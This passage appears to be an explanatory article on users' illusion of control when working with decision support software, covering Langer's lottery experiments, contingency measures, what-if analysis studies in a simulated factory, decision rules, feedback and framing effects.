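# Users' sense of control over decision support and automated systems

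## What a sense of control is and when it is an illusion

A sense of control is a person's belief or feeling that outcomes depend on what they do. People who work with forecasting software, decision aids and automated machines can be wrong about how much they affect the results. Psychologists first studied this error using dice, lotteries and flashing lights. Business software researchers began studying it in the 1990s, and the same questions now arise with AI systems that recommend, draft and decide.

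A manager uses a planning model to set production for the next quarter. The model is a decision support system, which is software that helps a person decide by supplying data, a model or a recommendation. She enters a production level and a number of workers, and the model predicts the cost. Testing possible decisions this way is called what-if analysis. She tries ten scenarios, chooses the cheapest, and feels surer of the plan than when she started.

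She may well be right, since ten trials can turn up a plan that she would have missed. But the trials don't change next quarter's demand, and if the model represents demand poorly, its cheapest plan may do no better in the factory than her first guess. Davis, Kottemann and Remus, in *What-if analysis and the illusion of control*, had people schedule production in a simulation. What-if analysis improved results for about half of them and worsened results for the rest, yet all but one believed that it had helped. The effect does not always appear. In *The effect of decision support systems on managerial performance and decision confidence*, subjects managed a company's liquid assets for 24 periods, half of them with a what-if tool, and the two groups mostly did not differ significantly in performance or confidence.

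### What "control" can mean

Actual control is how much a person's actions change the outcome. The manager has some control over her costs, because she sets production, but none over demand. Her sense of control, which many authors call perceived control, is how much control she believes or feels she has, and it may not match her actual control. Skinner (1996), in *A guide to constructs of control*, reviewed more than 100 terms that researchers had used and distinguished objective control, subjective control and experiences of control.

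Desire for control is the wish to have a say in an outcome, whether or not having it improves the outcome. A manager who insists on approving every order, even though she knows her approval almost never changes one, has a strong desire for control and a fairly accurate sense that she has little of it.

The sense of agency is the narrower and more immediate experience of causing an action and its effects. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, distinguishes a background feeling of agency, which accompanies voluntary movement without reflection, from a judgment of agency, which draws on beliefs and context. The two can differ. Someone alone in a room who gets an unexpected result from an action may not feel that they caused it but may still conclude that they must have. The manager has a sense of agency each time she changes an input and the predicted cost moves.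 That feeling is accurate for the prediction, but she could easily come to feel the same way about the factory's actual cost. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that researchers should also measure agency over decisions, because generative AI can influence what a person decides before they act.

Having a choice is different from having control. *Isolating the Effects of Control, Choice, and Prediction* (Langlois, Cramer and Mohagen, 2002) separated the two in an experiment. Participants believed that an envelope would determine whether they worked on a task for a short or a long time. Either the participant or the experimenter picked the envelope, and the envelopes held either different times or identical ones. A participant who picked between identical envelopes had a choice but no control over how long the task would last.

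### Langer's definition and the cues of skill

The psychologist Ellen Langer named the error in *The Illusion of Control* (1975), defining it as a person's expectation of success that is "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". A high expectation is not an illusion if the facts warrant it, as when a chess master expects to beat a beginner.

Langer's explanation starts from the difference between skill and luck. In a later book chapter, *The illusion of control* (online since 2013), Langer wrote that there is a causal link between behaviour and outcome in tasks of skill but not in matters of luck. In a task of skill, the person usually chooses materials and moves, gets involved, knows the task from practice, and often faces a rival whose ability matters. These features are good reasons for confidence when skill decides the result. Langer predicted that people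 would respond to the features themselves, and would therefore feel too confident when an experimenter built choice, involvement, familiarity or competition into a game of chance.

In her first study people cut cards against an opponent who acted either confident or nervous. An opponent's nerves cannot affect which card comes up, but in a task of skill they would be worth noticing. Another study dealt with involvement, and Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, give its figures. Some holders of a lottery ticket learned their three numbers one at a time over successive days, and others learned all three on the day of purchase. On the day of the draw Langer offered everyone a swap for a ticket in a different lottery with an obviously better chance of winning. Of the people who had learned their numbers gradually, 64 per cent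 kept the original ticket, against 32 per cent of the others. They were also more confident of winning. So the feature did more than warm people to their ticket: it led some of them to turn down better odds. (Langer ran separate experiments on familiarity and on letting people choose their ticket.)

A planning model has most of these features. The manager picks the inputs, works the model herself, and may have used it for years. TheorizeIt's *Illusion of control*, a summary of the theory for information systems researchers, adds that the error can be larger when an outcome depends on both skill and chance, as most business decisions do, because people can then credit their luck to their skill. *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control During Decision Support System Use* (Kahai, Solieri and Felo, 1998) defines the illusion for users of such software as an unwarranted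 inflation in expectations of success.

The theory changes when it is applied to software, though. The belief that one's choice of lottery ticket matters is always false, but the choice of inputs to a planning model does change the plan, and some inputs are better than others. Clark and Wohl make the same point about poker and sports betting, where players overestimate a skill that does affect the result, so their belief is exaggerated but not wholly illusory. Research on decision support therefore needs to measure both how much control users have and how much they think they have.

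### Two ways to put a number on the error

Langer's definition leads directly to a measure that can be called the expectation gap, which is the probability of success a person states minus the probability the facts warrant. If the gap is positive, the person overestimates their chance of success.

The other measure is contingency, usually written ΔP. It leaves expectations aside and asks what difference the action makes:

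$$\Delta P = P(\text{success} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{no action})$$

A ΔP of +1 means complete control, 0 means none, and −1 means that the action always prevents the outcome. Researchers detect an illusion by comparing ΔP with the control people say they have. Msetfi, Kornbrot and colleagues (2015) used a typical set-up in *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*. A blue triangle appears on a screen 40 times, and each time the participant may press the space bar or leave it alone. A ping then follows with 75 per cent probability, whether or not the participant pressed. Someone who presses on 20 trials hears a ping on about 15 of them and on about 15 of the other 20, so ΔP is zero. At the end, the participant rates their control over the ping on a slider from −100 (totally prevents it) through 0 to 100 (total control).

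ΔP is still zero if the ping occurs 25 per cent of the time whether or not the person acts. Yet people tend to rate their control higher when the outcome is frequent, and Msetfi and colleagues trace this result through several decades of experiments. So a run of good quarters could raise the manager's sense of control even if nothing she did contributed to them.

Suppose that her plans meet their cost target in 50 per cent of quarters, with or without the planning tool, but she expects them to meet it in 70 per cent of quarters when she uses the tool. Her actual control through the tool is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, and her expectation is 20 points too high. She might be just as hopeful without the tool, so a researcher has to ask what she expects both with and without it to learn whether she credits it with any effect. The table gives three users who face the same facts.

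| User | Expects with the tool | Expects without it | Expectation gap with the tool | Control credited to the tool | Actual control through the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believes in the tool | 70% | 50% | +20 points | +20 points | 0 |
| Optimistic in general | 70% | 70% | +20 points | 0 | 0 |
| Gloomy about unaided work | 50% | 30% | 0 | +20 points | 0 |

The optimist is too hopeful about the business but has no illusion about the tool. The gloomy user correctly forecasts how her aided plans will turn out, but she is as wrong about the tool as the believer is. A study that measures only expectations of success will therefore count the optimist as having the illusion and miss the gloomy user.

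The manager could also underestimate the tool's effect. If the tool raised success from 50 to 65 per cent and she expected 55, her estimate would be 10 points too low. Calibration is how closely people's estimates of their own or a system's performance match actual performance. *An Examination of Decision Confidence and Illusion of Control* (Mathiyalakan, 2008) explains that in decision support, the term usually means the match between a person's confidence in a decision and its objective quality.

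Both measures need a figure that is rarely available at work. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* explains that an experimenter has to know the actual level of control and be able to adjust it, which is almost never the case in the real world. The manager sees each quarter once, either with the tool or without it. If she opens the tool mainly when trouble is coming, comparing past quarters will mislead her, because a useless tool will look harmful. This is why so much of the evidence on software comes from simulated factories and companies.

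### Why different measures give different answers

Researchers have inferred a sense of control from questionnaires, confidence ratings, bets and behavior. These measures are not interchangeable, though researchers often write as if they were.

What a questionnaire measures depends heavily on the item. Mathiyalakan's subjects played loan officers and rated how far they agreed that they could predict a loan default accurately. Someone can agree with that and still believe that they have no influence over whether the borrower repays the loan. Even answers to two questions about the same task can follow different patterns. In *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency*, ratings of control were highest when successes became more frequent as the task went on, but people's estimates of how often they had succeeded did not vary with the order of successes.

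A bet mixes what a person believes with how much risk they like, and it can also reflect how much they would enjoy a win that felt like their own doing. Behaviour is even harder to interpret. People who refuse to swap a lottery ticket may think it is more likely to win, as Langer suggests. Clark and Wohl list other reasons that require no mistake about the odds, such as that people value a thing more once they own it and can imagine how awful they would feel if the ticket they gave away won. The choice of measure seems to matter, because Clark and Wohl report that Robert Ladouceur's group in Quebec struggled to reproduce Langer's effects when it used confidence ratings and bets on coin tosses and dice. The blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes a 1995 article by Kuhberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber, whose four experiments all failed to replicate Langer's findings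 and related work. Measures of the sense of agency have a similar problem, as Kong notes that direct judgments and indirect indicators often do not correlate.

People may falsely report control because they draw a reasonable inference from ambiguous evidence, rather than because they have an inflated view of themselves. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, Yon, Bunce and Press (2020) asked 48 adults to rotate a hand, hidden from view, while a dot moved on a screen. On half of the 300 trials the dot followed the hand, and on the others it replayed a movement from an earlier trial. Participants claimed control on 88 per cent of the trials where they had it and on 36 per cent of the trials where they did not. A replayed movement sometimes matched the hand closely by chance, and a model in which people responded only to the closeness of the match reproduced the false claims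 about as well as a model with an added bias towards claiming control. Yon, Bunce and Press offer this as a proof of concept. If it carries over to planning, a manager who credits her plan for a good quarter that followed it by chance is making a reasonable inference from too little data, and more data should help her.

### Believing in the tool and believing in oneself

Skinner's framework distinguishes, among other things, the agents, means and ends of control. In the example, the manager is the agent, the software is the means and a low cost is the end. She can believe that the software lowers costs (a belief about means and ends) without believing that she can bring costs down (a belief about herself), and vice versa.

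Research on causal judgment suggests that people can be wrong about whether an action produces an outcome even when the action isn't their own. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* describes people who came to believe that a fake medicine worked just from observing or hearing that someone took it and felt better. On that account, people are prone to a general illusion of causality, and the illusion of control is the special case in which the supposed cause is their own action.

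A decision rule is a fixed formula that turns the available data into a recommended decision, such as a production level calculated from current stock and forecast sales. Following one can improve results and leave a manager with less to do, so her belief in the method rises while her sense of control falls. Davis and Kottemann (1995), in *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task*, observe that rules capable of significantly improving decisions have existed for many years and that decision makers have "stubbornly resisted" them. Managers can also believe too little in decision support systems. *DSS Effectiveness in Marketing Resource Allocation Decisions* contains evidence that managers may get substantially more from a good system than they notice.

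Davis, Kottemann and Remus found that nearly everyone thought what-if analysis had helped, which is a belief about a tool. It is an illusion of control only if people's own activity with the tool produced the belief. A clean test would give one group the tool and show a second group the same scenarios already worked out. If the first group expected more success, their activity would be the likely cause. If both groups expected the same, seeing the numbers would have been enough to produce the belief.

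### Relying on a system

Reliance is acting on a system's output. It is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have to rely on a system they trust very little. Overreliance is following the output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Counting how often people agree with a system does not show whether they are over-relying, under-relying or judging well, so Raees and Papangelis want studies to record whether each piece of advice was correct.

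Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than the alternative, which is often the person's own judgment. Raees and Papangelis list confidence in deciding without advice as one reason people turn down AI advice.

Systems also differ in how much influence they give their users. Suppose a rule recommends 400 units to a manager. If she can enter 450 instead, she has outcome control, the power to change or override the output. If she cannot change the 400 but can tell the system which sales figures to use, she has process control, an influence on how the system produces its output. If she can only read how the rule arrived at 400, she has insight, which is information about how a system works or what it will do next, without any power to change it.

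## How trying out alternatives in a model raises confidence

In a what-if analysis, a manager first enters the facts she cannot change, such as her current stock and the demand she expects, and then tries one plan after another. The computer calculates the cost of each plan, but she decides which plans to try and when to stop, so she can miss the best plan if she doesn't think of it.

Davis, Kotteman and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in What-if Analysis*, describe what-if analysis as one of the most widely used features of decision support systems and name Excel among the programs that offer it. In the experiments they review, people with computer support sometimes made better decisions than people without it, sometimes worse ones, and often equally good ones. They suspected that people overestimate how much what-if analysis helps. Much of the evidence for this comes from a single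 simulated factory.

### The planning task

Fred Davis and Jeffrey Kottemann reported two experiments with this factory in *User Perceptions of Decision Support Effectiveness* (1994). In each period the planner chooses how many workers to employ and how many units to make. The cost of the period has three parts:

$$C_t = 64.3\,(W_t - W_{t-1})^2 + 0.8\,(P_t - 5.67\,W_t)^2 + c\,(I_t - 320)^2$$

W is the number of workers, P is production and I is the stock at the end of the period, which equals the starting stock plus production minus demand. The first part is the cost of hiring or dismissing people. The second is the cost of overtime or idleness, which arises whenever production is above or below the workforce's normal output of 5.67 units per worker. The third is the cost of holding more or less than the ideal stock of 320 units, where c is the weight on missing that level. The formula squares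 each difference, so doubling a difference quadruples its cost.

Suppose the factory has 440 workers and 320 units in stock, and demand is 2,500. The planner raises the workforce to 450 and makes 2,500 units. Hiring ten people costs 64.3 × 10² = 6,430. The 450 workers would normally make 2,551.5 units, so they have idle time worth 51.5 units, which costs 0.8 × 51.5², or about 2,122. Stock stays at 320, which adds no cost. The total is about 8,552.

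If she had kept 440 workers, they would have made 2,494.8 units in regular hours, and the remaining 5.2 units would have cost about 22 in overtime. Ten unnecessary hires therefore account for nearly the whole bill. A real advantage of a what-if tool is that she could run both plans and see this in a few seconds. But the workforce she picks now is also the starting point for the next period, so a planner who tests one period at a time can choose the cheapest option each time and still be poorly prepared when demand changes.

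### What managers believed about the tool

In the first experiment, 45 managers planned 24 periods with and without the what-if tool. Their costs did not differ significantly between the two conditions. With the tool, 26 managers had lower costs and 19 had higher costs, a split that could easily occur by chance. Yet 39 of the 45 believed that the tool had helped them, including at least 13 of the 19 who did worse with it.

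Some of the 26 were probably mistaken too, because they had easier periods with the tool and credited the software. Even if the tool makes no difference on average, about half of a group will happen to do better in the periods when they have it. So at least 13 of the believers were mistaken, and the true number was probably higher.

Feedback did little to correct this belief among the 19 who had done worse. Subjects in the 1991 study by Davis and colleagues also kept their mistaken beliefs after seeing results that showed they had done worse with the tool. Davis and colleagues cite other research linking people's acceptance of a system to how well they think they perform with it. A tool can therefore stay in use for years because people feel effective with it, even if it doesn't improve their performance.

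One plausible reason people ignore their own results is that the cost in each period depends on demand and earlier decisions as well as on the tool. A manager can therefore attribute a high cost to the circumstances of that period. She would need the motivation to compare her total costs with and without the tool to see that it made no difference. The next experiments suggest that the form of feedback matters, though they concern belief in a decision rule rather than in what-if analysis.

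Another problem is that the managers in the first experiment worked both with and without the tool, so when they answered questions about it, they may have guessed that the researchers expected it to help. Kottemann, Davis and Remus (1994), in *Computer-Assisted Decision Making*, avoided part of this problem by comparing separate groups, one with what-if analysis and one without. The group with the tool was highly confident but performed no better than the other group.

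Mathiyalakan later reported that the what-if group performed significantly worse than the others, but Davis and colleagues (1996) cite the experiment as finding no significant difference in decision quality. The Davis account is safer to rely on because two of them had worked on the experiment. Either way, the group's performance did not justify its confidence.

### The rule that people could have used

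In the second experiment in the 1994 paper, Davis and Kottemann offered 52 students a simple decision rule for the same factory, to compare with what-if analysis. If the students had followed the rule, their plans would have cost about $0.47 million. The plans they actually made cost about $6.6 million, roughly fourteen times as much.

A gap that large seems absurd until one looks at what the squared terms do. Imagine that demand jumps from 2,500 to 2,800 units when the factory has 440 workers and 320 units in stock. The planner can hire, use overtime, or let the stock run down, and a formula can divide the work among the three. The formula below illustrates the type and is not the one that the students saw. It minimises the cost of a single period on the assumption that c, the weight on stock, is 0.08. It starts from the gap S between the production that would bring stock to exactly 320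 and the amount that the present workforce would normally make:

$$S = (D_t + 320 - I_{t-1}) - 5.67\,W_{t-1}$$

D is demand. The two decisions then follow:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + 0.0062\,S$$

$$P_t = D_t + 320 - I_{t-1} - 0.877\,S$$

With demand at 2,800, S is 305.2. The formula gives a plan to hire two people, make 2,532 units and let the stock fall to 52. The table compares this plan with three plans that a person might try.

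| Response to the jump in demand | Workers | Production | Stock at the end | Cost of the period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hire enough people to meet it in normal hours | 494 | 2,800 | 320 | about 187,500 |
| Keep the workforce and use overtime | 440 | 2,800 | 320 | about 74,500 |
| Change nothing and let the stock fall | 440 | 2,500 | 20 | about 7,200 |
| Follow the formula | 442 | 2,532 | 52 | about 6,500 |

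Hiring to meet demand seems responsible, but here it costs almost thirty times as much as the formula's plan. Letting the stock run down is nearly the best choice, although it seems careless. A serious rule would also look further ahead, because the planner has to rebuild the stock at some point. A person with a what-if tool could find the cheap plans in this table only by trying plans that seem negligent. If she tries 480, 490 and 500 workers, even the cheapest of the three will be very expensive, but she will be satisfied that she picked the best of them.

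Mathiyalakan reports that the students were indifferent between what-if analysis and the rule, even though the rule would have saved them a great deal of money. This result is more damaging than the first experiment's, because managers who rate a useless tool as highly as a much better method may never switch to the better one, which is worse than wasting a little time on a harmless tool.

Davis and Kottemann tried two ways of changing the students' minds. Feedback about the rule changed students' beliefs about it but not how much they used it. Telling them that the rule did better than 90 per cent of their peers changed neither.

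### When feedback worked

Davis and Kottemann tried again with 157 subjects and published the results in 1995. Much as before, people in the base case underestimated the rule, which vastly outperformed them. Davis and Kottemann then gave some subjects feedback comparing their own performance with how well they would have done using the rule. This time feedback raised all three measures: how useful people thought the rule was, how much they used it, and how well they performed.

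Feedback on the rule changed beliefs in both experiments, but it changed behaviour only in the 1995 one. This may be because the 1995 experiment had three times as many people, so it could detect a change in behaviour that the 1994 experiment would miss. The 1995 result therefore deserves more weight, and the 1994 result is only weak evidence that feedback has no effect on use.

Davis and Kottemann attribute their success to explicit aggregate feedback, a total that sets the person's results beside the rule's results. Unlike the feedback that failed to shift belief in what-if analysis, this total lets people compare the two without guessing, and it averages out good and bad periods. A manager who sees only that last quarter went badly has no such comparison or average. This feedback is easy to produce for a formula, because a formula gives the same answer every time and anyone can calculate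 afterwards what following it would have cost. Nobody can calculate what a particular manager would have decided without her what-if tool, so at work it is much easier to show through feedback that a rule is good than that a what-if tool is useless.

In the 1995 study, describing the rule's benefits had a smaller effect. It did not significantly change how useful people thought the rule was, but it did raise two measures of how closely they followed it. Among people who received no feedback, following the rule more closely also improved their performance. Among those who received feedback, the description brought no further improvement, perhaps because feedback had already produced most of the gain.

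Apart from overconfidence in her own trials, a planner may leave a formula unused because she does not understand why it recommends letting the stock fall to 52. Kayande, De Bruyn and colleagues, in *How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in DSS Affects DSS Evaluations*, argue that many model-based systems do little to help users understand what drives the recommendations, and that users who feel uncertain about the recommendations may avoid the system. What-if analysis does not have this problem, because the user thought of the plan herself. She may also be more willing to follow a formula if she can adjust its answer.

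### Where confidence did not rise

The factory results are less convincing because other tasks do not reliably show the same pattern. The clearest case is the liquid-assets experiment in *The effect of decision support systems on managerial performance and decision confidence*, where having a what-if tool mostly made no significant difference. All participants could see graphs of how the assets were performing, and those who had the tool were free to ignore it. The researchers took four measures of confidence at eight points during the task.

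The exception was that the best-performing quarter of the people with the tool were more confident than the best-performing quarter of those without it, and the same was true of the worst-performing quarters. The extra confidence might be justified for the best performers, but for the worst performers it looks like the error that Davis and Kottemann describe. However, four measures at eight points give 32 opportunities for a difference to appear, and dividing the subjects into quarters adds more, so this result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it much.

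Participants' ratings on an agree-or-disagree scale were more inflated than their answers given as frequencies, whether or not they used the tool. Some of the disagreement between studies could therefore come from what the researchers asked. Whether a tool helped, whether it beats working unaided, and whether one's decision is good are different questions, and the factory experiments relied heavily on the first two.

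Mathiyalakan describes another study that did not find the error, conducted earlier with James Marsden. Subjects acted as commercial lending officers and decided how much to lend. One version of the software showed how a proposed loan would change the applicant's income statement and balance sheet, and the other did not. The what-if feature did not improve performance, just as in the factory study, but the subjects judged its value accurately.

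Unlike in the factory study, subjects in the lending study earned more for better decisions and paid to use the system. Mathiyalakan argues that people do not form an illusion of control when they know the costs and have a reason to maximise profit. That seems too strong a conclusion from this comparison, since the tasks differed in many other ways. A lender who tests different amounts for one applicant sees only a few lines of an account change, which is perhaps less absorbing than running a factory. Charging for each trial could still plausibly help by making users ask whether the last one was worth it, but what-if runs are free in most offices.

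Studies of groups are also inconsistent. Mathiyalakan cites one in which groups with decision support made no better decisions but felt more confident, and another in which groups with support made better decisions but felt no more confident. *DSS Effectiveness in Marketing Resource Allocation Decisions* reports the second pattern among people who allocated sales effort and chose which customers to target. Those with a high-quality model made objectively better decisions than those with only Excel, but they did not necessarily rate their decisions higher. Expert judges, who stood in for top management, also had trouble telling which decisions were good.

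This second pattern can be reconciled with the factory, because Excel is itself a what-if tool. As with the students, the comparison was between a better method and a familiar tool for trying things out, and in both cases people did not feel that the better method was better. Confidence seems to depend on something other than the quality of the decision, so it can be too high or too low.

As a remedy, the marketing researchers suggest that systems give users feedback on the likely outcomes of the options they consider, so that people see the benefit of the system. A what-if tool already gives this feedback, and the factory managers who used one saw benefits that were not there. Such feedback may well make people like a good system more, but it would probably also make them like a bad system more.

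### Typing in the plans or seeing the results

If what-if analysis does raise users' confidence, two parts of the activity could explain why. Users put effort into entering plan after plan, and they see many possible futures, some of them good. Davis and colleagues set out both explanations in 1996 and proposed an experiment to distinguish between them.

The first explanation, from Langer, is that active involvement is one of the cues of skill that make people too confident. Entering numbers into a model involves managers in a way that working unaided or reading off a rule's answer does not.

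The second explanation is that people judge an event to be more likely when they can easily imagine it, whether or not they feel in control. A manager who has seen ten scenarios, several of them profitable, can picture success more easily than one who has seen none. A decision rule produces only one scenario, which might help explain why people were no more impressed by it, even though it was a far better method.

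In the factory experiments, people took significantly longer with what-if analysis than without it. As Davis and colleagues recognised, this is compatible with involvement as the cause but does not isolate it. The other explanation fits just as well, because looking at predicted results also takes time. The extra time could have gone into typing, reading or thinking. The time spent could also raise confidence in a way that neither explanation covers, because people who have put an hour into a plan may want to believe that the hour was worth it.

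Their design separates entering inputs from seeing results. Everyone would see a model, a base-case plan and its outcome, then receive the inputs for ten more scenarios in varying order. Half would type the inputs into the computer and half would only read them. Within each half, some would see the model's predicted results and some would not. Afterwards, all would rate their confidence in the decision, how involved they felt and how easily they could imagine success. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

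| Group | Types in the inputs | Sees the results | Confidence if involvement is the cause | Confidence if ease of imagining is the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | No | Lower | Lower |
| 2 | No | Yes | Lower | Higher |
| 3 | Yes | No | Higher | Lower |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Higher | Higher |

Groups 2 and 3 decide the matter. If both causes operate, group 4 should be the most confident and group 1 the least.

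The researchers planned to run the experiment in summer 1996 with at least 60 business students, but they seem not to have published any results. The proposal is therefore useful as an analysis of the problem, but it is not evidence for either explanation.

Even with good results, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of typing. It would have compared 30 people who typed with 30 who did not, and with groups of that size, only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more can be detected reliably.

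A more basic problem with the typing condition is that the subjects would have copied scenarios somebody else had chosen. A real manager chooses her own, and choice is itself one of Langer's cues. If group 3 had turned out no more confident than group 1, this would have shown that copying numbers does not raise confidence. It would have left open the more interesting possibility that thinking up a plan and testing it does.

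Seeing results also differs from typing because it gives people information. A person who has seen ten predicted costs can often choose a better plan than one who has not, so some of the extra confidence in groups 2 and 4 would be justified rather than an illusion. To find out how much, the researchers would have needed to compare confidence with the quality of the decisions, but the proposal's outcome measures are all questionnaire items.

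### What later work adds

The first explanation is also relevant to *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control*, which found that when sources of the illusion of control led people to expect different levels of success, their performance did not differ accordingly.

In three experimental surveys for *The effect of interactivity on decision confidence and outcome expectations*, Lee (2013) varied how interactive a computer system was, for example by changing the ways people could work with it and how much its responses depended on their previous actions. People who perceived more interactivity expected better outcomes and were more confident in their decisions. Absorption in the task statistically explained both links, and the feeling of control was the most important of absorption's five components.

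Lee's result supports the explanation that a sense of control raises confidence, and it goes further than the factory experiments because the study measured that feeling. But an interactive system usually lets people do more and see more at the same time, so the result does not settle the question the 1996 design raised. The analysis also relies on self-reports, and confidence may lead people to report more control rather than the other way around.

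Lee's most surprising result is that interactivity raised both confidence in the decision and expectations of the outcome, but the two were not significantly related. Lee attributes the higher expectations to an illusion of control that users get from involvement and choice. Lee thinks confidence in the decision has more varied sources, including the reasons people construct for their choice as they go along.

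That last source seems important for what-if analysis. A manager who has tried ten plans can explain to her boss why she rejected nine of them. Someone who worked unaided, or who followed a rule, has much less to say. The manager's confidence may partly reflect how well she can defend the plan, which is different from how well the plan will do.

### Picking the best of many predictions

Trying out more alternatives can also raise confidence for a purely statistical reason. Suppose a manager tests ten plans that would all really cost 100,000. Her model is imperfect, so each prediction is off by a random amount, typically 5,000 up or down. She picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. On average that prediction will be about 92,300, because the plan that looks cheapest is usually the one whose cost the model underestimated most. She therefore expects to save 7,700 that she will not save.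 Testing more plans makes the best one look even cheaper, with the lowest prediction averaging about 90,700 for twenty plans, but its true cost is still 100,000.

This explanation applies only when the model's errors differ from plan to plan. In the factory, the cost formula is exact, so errors could come only from the demand figure. The explanation also doesn't account for why people kept believing in the tool after they had seen their actual costs. But business models contain plenty of error, and even an unbiased manager would be overconfident if she took her model's best prediction at face value.

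The causes call for different remedies. If users become overconfident because they type in the plans themselves, they should be less confident when the software generates the scenarios. If the cause is that good outcomes come too easily to mind, the software could show how each plan does when demand is lower than expected. Neither remedy would correct the error in the last example, where the manager has to lower the prediction for the winning plan, and lower it more the more plans she has tried.

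## Familiarity with the system and the framing of the problem

A manager who has used the same planning model for five years knows its menus and can often guess what it will recommend before she runs it. This familiarity may improve her planning, or it may only make her more confident. The wording of the problem may also affect her confidence. The evidence on familiarity goes back to Langer's experiments with lottery tickets.

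### Letters, symbols and practice

In her third study, Langer gave each person one of 26 tickets in a draw with a single winner. Some tickets carried a letter and others an unfamiliar symbol, and only some people could choose their own ticket. *Information about objective probability of a lottery and the illusion of control* (Chodzyńska and Polak, 2020) reports that two days before the draw, an experimenter phoned each person and offered to exchange the ticket for one in another lottery, where the chance of winning was 1 in 21. Accepting would have raised the chance from 3.8 to 4.8 per cent. People with letters were less likely to accept than people with symbols, and people who had chosen their ticket were less likely to accept than people who had not.

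In Langer's fourth study, people played a game of chance that was new to them, and only some of them practised it first. Practice could not improve anyone's results, but *The multidimensionality of illusory judgments* (Presson, 1997) reports that it still produced responses that suggested an illusion of control. So Langer had tested familiarity with both the materials and one's own part in the game. The manager has both kinds of familiarity, since she knows the demand figures and how to run the model.

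Preference is a simpler explanation for the result with letters than a belief in control. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that people who chose a ticket may have liked the letter or symbol on it. This objection seems even stronger for familiarity, because many people like their own initial, while hardly anyone has a favourite among symbols they have never seen.

Chodzyńska and Polak avoided this problem by asking people about their chances. They had 120 students choose one of 25 cards, which showed either letters or runes. The students then used a slider from 0 to 100 per cent to show how much they believed they would win, before a computer drew the winning card. The averages were almost identical, at about 30 per cent for letters and 31 per cent for runes, but the study was small enough to miss an effect of several points. Because 25 letters might have looked odd to people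 whose alphabet has 32, Chodzyńska and Polak ran a second experiment with the whole Polish alphabet. They again found no effect of familiarity.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. Presson gave 182 students several tasks from this literature and found that their predictions of how well they would guess dice and coins did not group statistically with their judgments of how much a key controlled a light. People can be prone to one of these errors without being prone to the other.

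Reviews of the field are more favourable to Langer. *Illusions of Control*, a review article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, lists familiarity among the conditions under which the error is particularly likely. *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Stefan and David, puts the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.49 to 0.75), which would place the average person in the experimental group above about 73 per cent of the comparison group. But this average combines several causes, so it doesn't show whether familiar symbols are one of them. On balance, the evidence that familiar symbols inflate people's expectations looks weak, and practice is a better analogy for software.

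### Kahai, Solieri and Felo's experiment

In *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control*, Kahai, Solieri and Felo moved these ideas from lotteries to decision support systems. Their laboratory experiment identified three things that raised users' expectations of success:

- building the model and entering the data themselves;
- familiarity with running the model and with the decision situation;
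- a wording of the problem that encouraged the same option as the normative solution, meaning the option that a standard rule for good decisions would select.

To illustrate the third cause, suppose that a cooling failure threatens 600 crates of fruit. Plan A will certainly save 200 crates. Plan B has a 40 per cent chance of saving all 600 and a 60 per cent chance of saving none. A manager who faces many such choices should pick plan B, because it saves more crates on average (0.4 × 600 = 240).

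A manager's software could describe two plans for 600 crates by how many crates they save or by how many they lose. In the second version, plan A loses 400 crates for certain, while plan B has a 40 per cent chance of losing none and a 60 per cent chance of losing all 600. The facts are the same in both versions, but people tend to prefer the sure thing when they read about gains and to gamble when they read about losses. The first version therefore nudges the manager towards A and the second towards B. Which version nudges her towards the better plan depends on the odds.

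| Chance that plan B saves everything | Average saved by A | Average saved by B | Better plan | Wording that encourages it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 200 | 180 | A | Crates saved |
| 40% | 200 | 240 | B | Crates lost |

According to Kahai and colleagues, the manager will expect more success when the wording and the normative solution agree. One plausible reason is that she feels no conflict. If the model's figures favour plan B, they seem to confirm her own judgment when the wording has already made her inclined to gamble, but may leave her uneasy when it has made her cautious.

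Higher expectations in the experiment did not go with better performance, so the wording seems to have raised people's confidence more than it improved their decisions. Expecting more success would be reasonable if the wording had led people to better plans.

The published abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size, the task or the number of participants, which limits what one can conclude. A small experiment could easily miss a real difference in performance. The comparison also does not show which group misjudged its chances. The people who built the model may have been right while the others were too pessimistic. Settling this would require comparing each group's expectations with its actual rate of success.

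### What people did with their higher expectations

People who expected more success were more satisfied, were in a better mood, and had less desire to think further before making the final decision. These are associations, so a good mood could also have made people more hopeful.

Satisfaction is a common way to judge business software. A company that tests two versions of a planning tool and keeps the one users prefer may therefore be choosing the version that makes them expect more, even if their plans are no better. That version may also lead users to stop thinking sooner, which saves time if the plan is good, but the experiment suggests that users' expectations are a poor guide to whether it is.

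Kahai and colleagues also found that higher expectations were more likely to go with a preference for refining the existing model than for creating another one. This may be their most important result for practice, because refining a model leaves its basic assumptions unchanged.

Suppose that a model forecasts demand from last year's sales and ignores a new competitor. Ignoring the competitor puts the forecast 200 units too high, and inaccurate sales figures add a random error of typically 50 units. The typical total error combines the two:

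$$\sqrt{200^2 + 50^2} \approx 206$$

If the manager refines her data until the random error is only 25 units, the total error falls to about 202. If she instead leaves her data as they were and builds a new model that halves the error from the competitor, it falls to about 112. Refining the data gives her something to do and improves the forecast slightly, and she could easily feel that she has been thorough. Refining is the right choice when the assumptions are sound and the data are poor, but a confident user has little reason to check whether that is the case.

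### Two other meanings of framing
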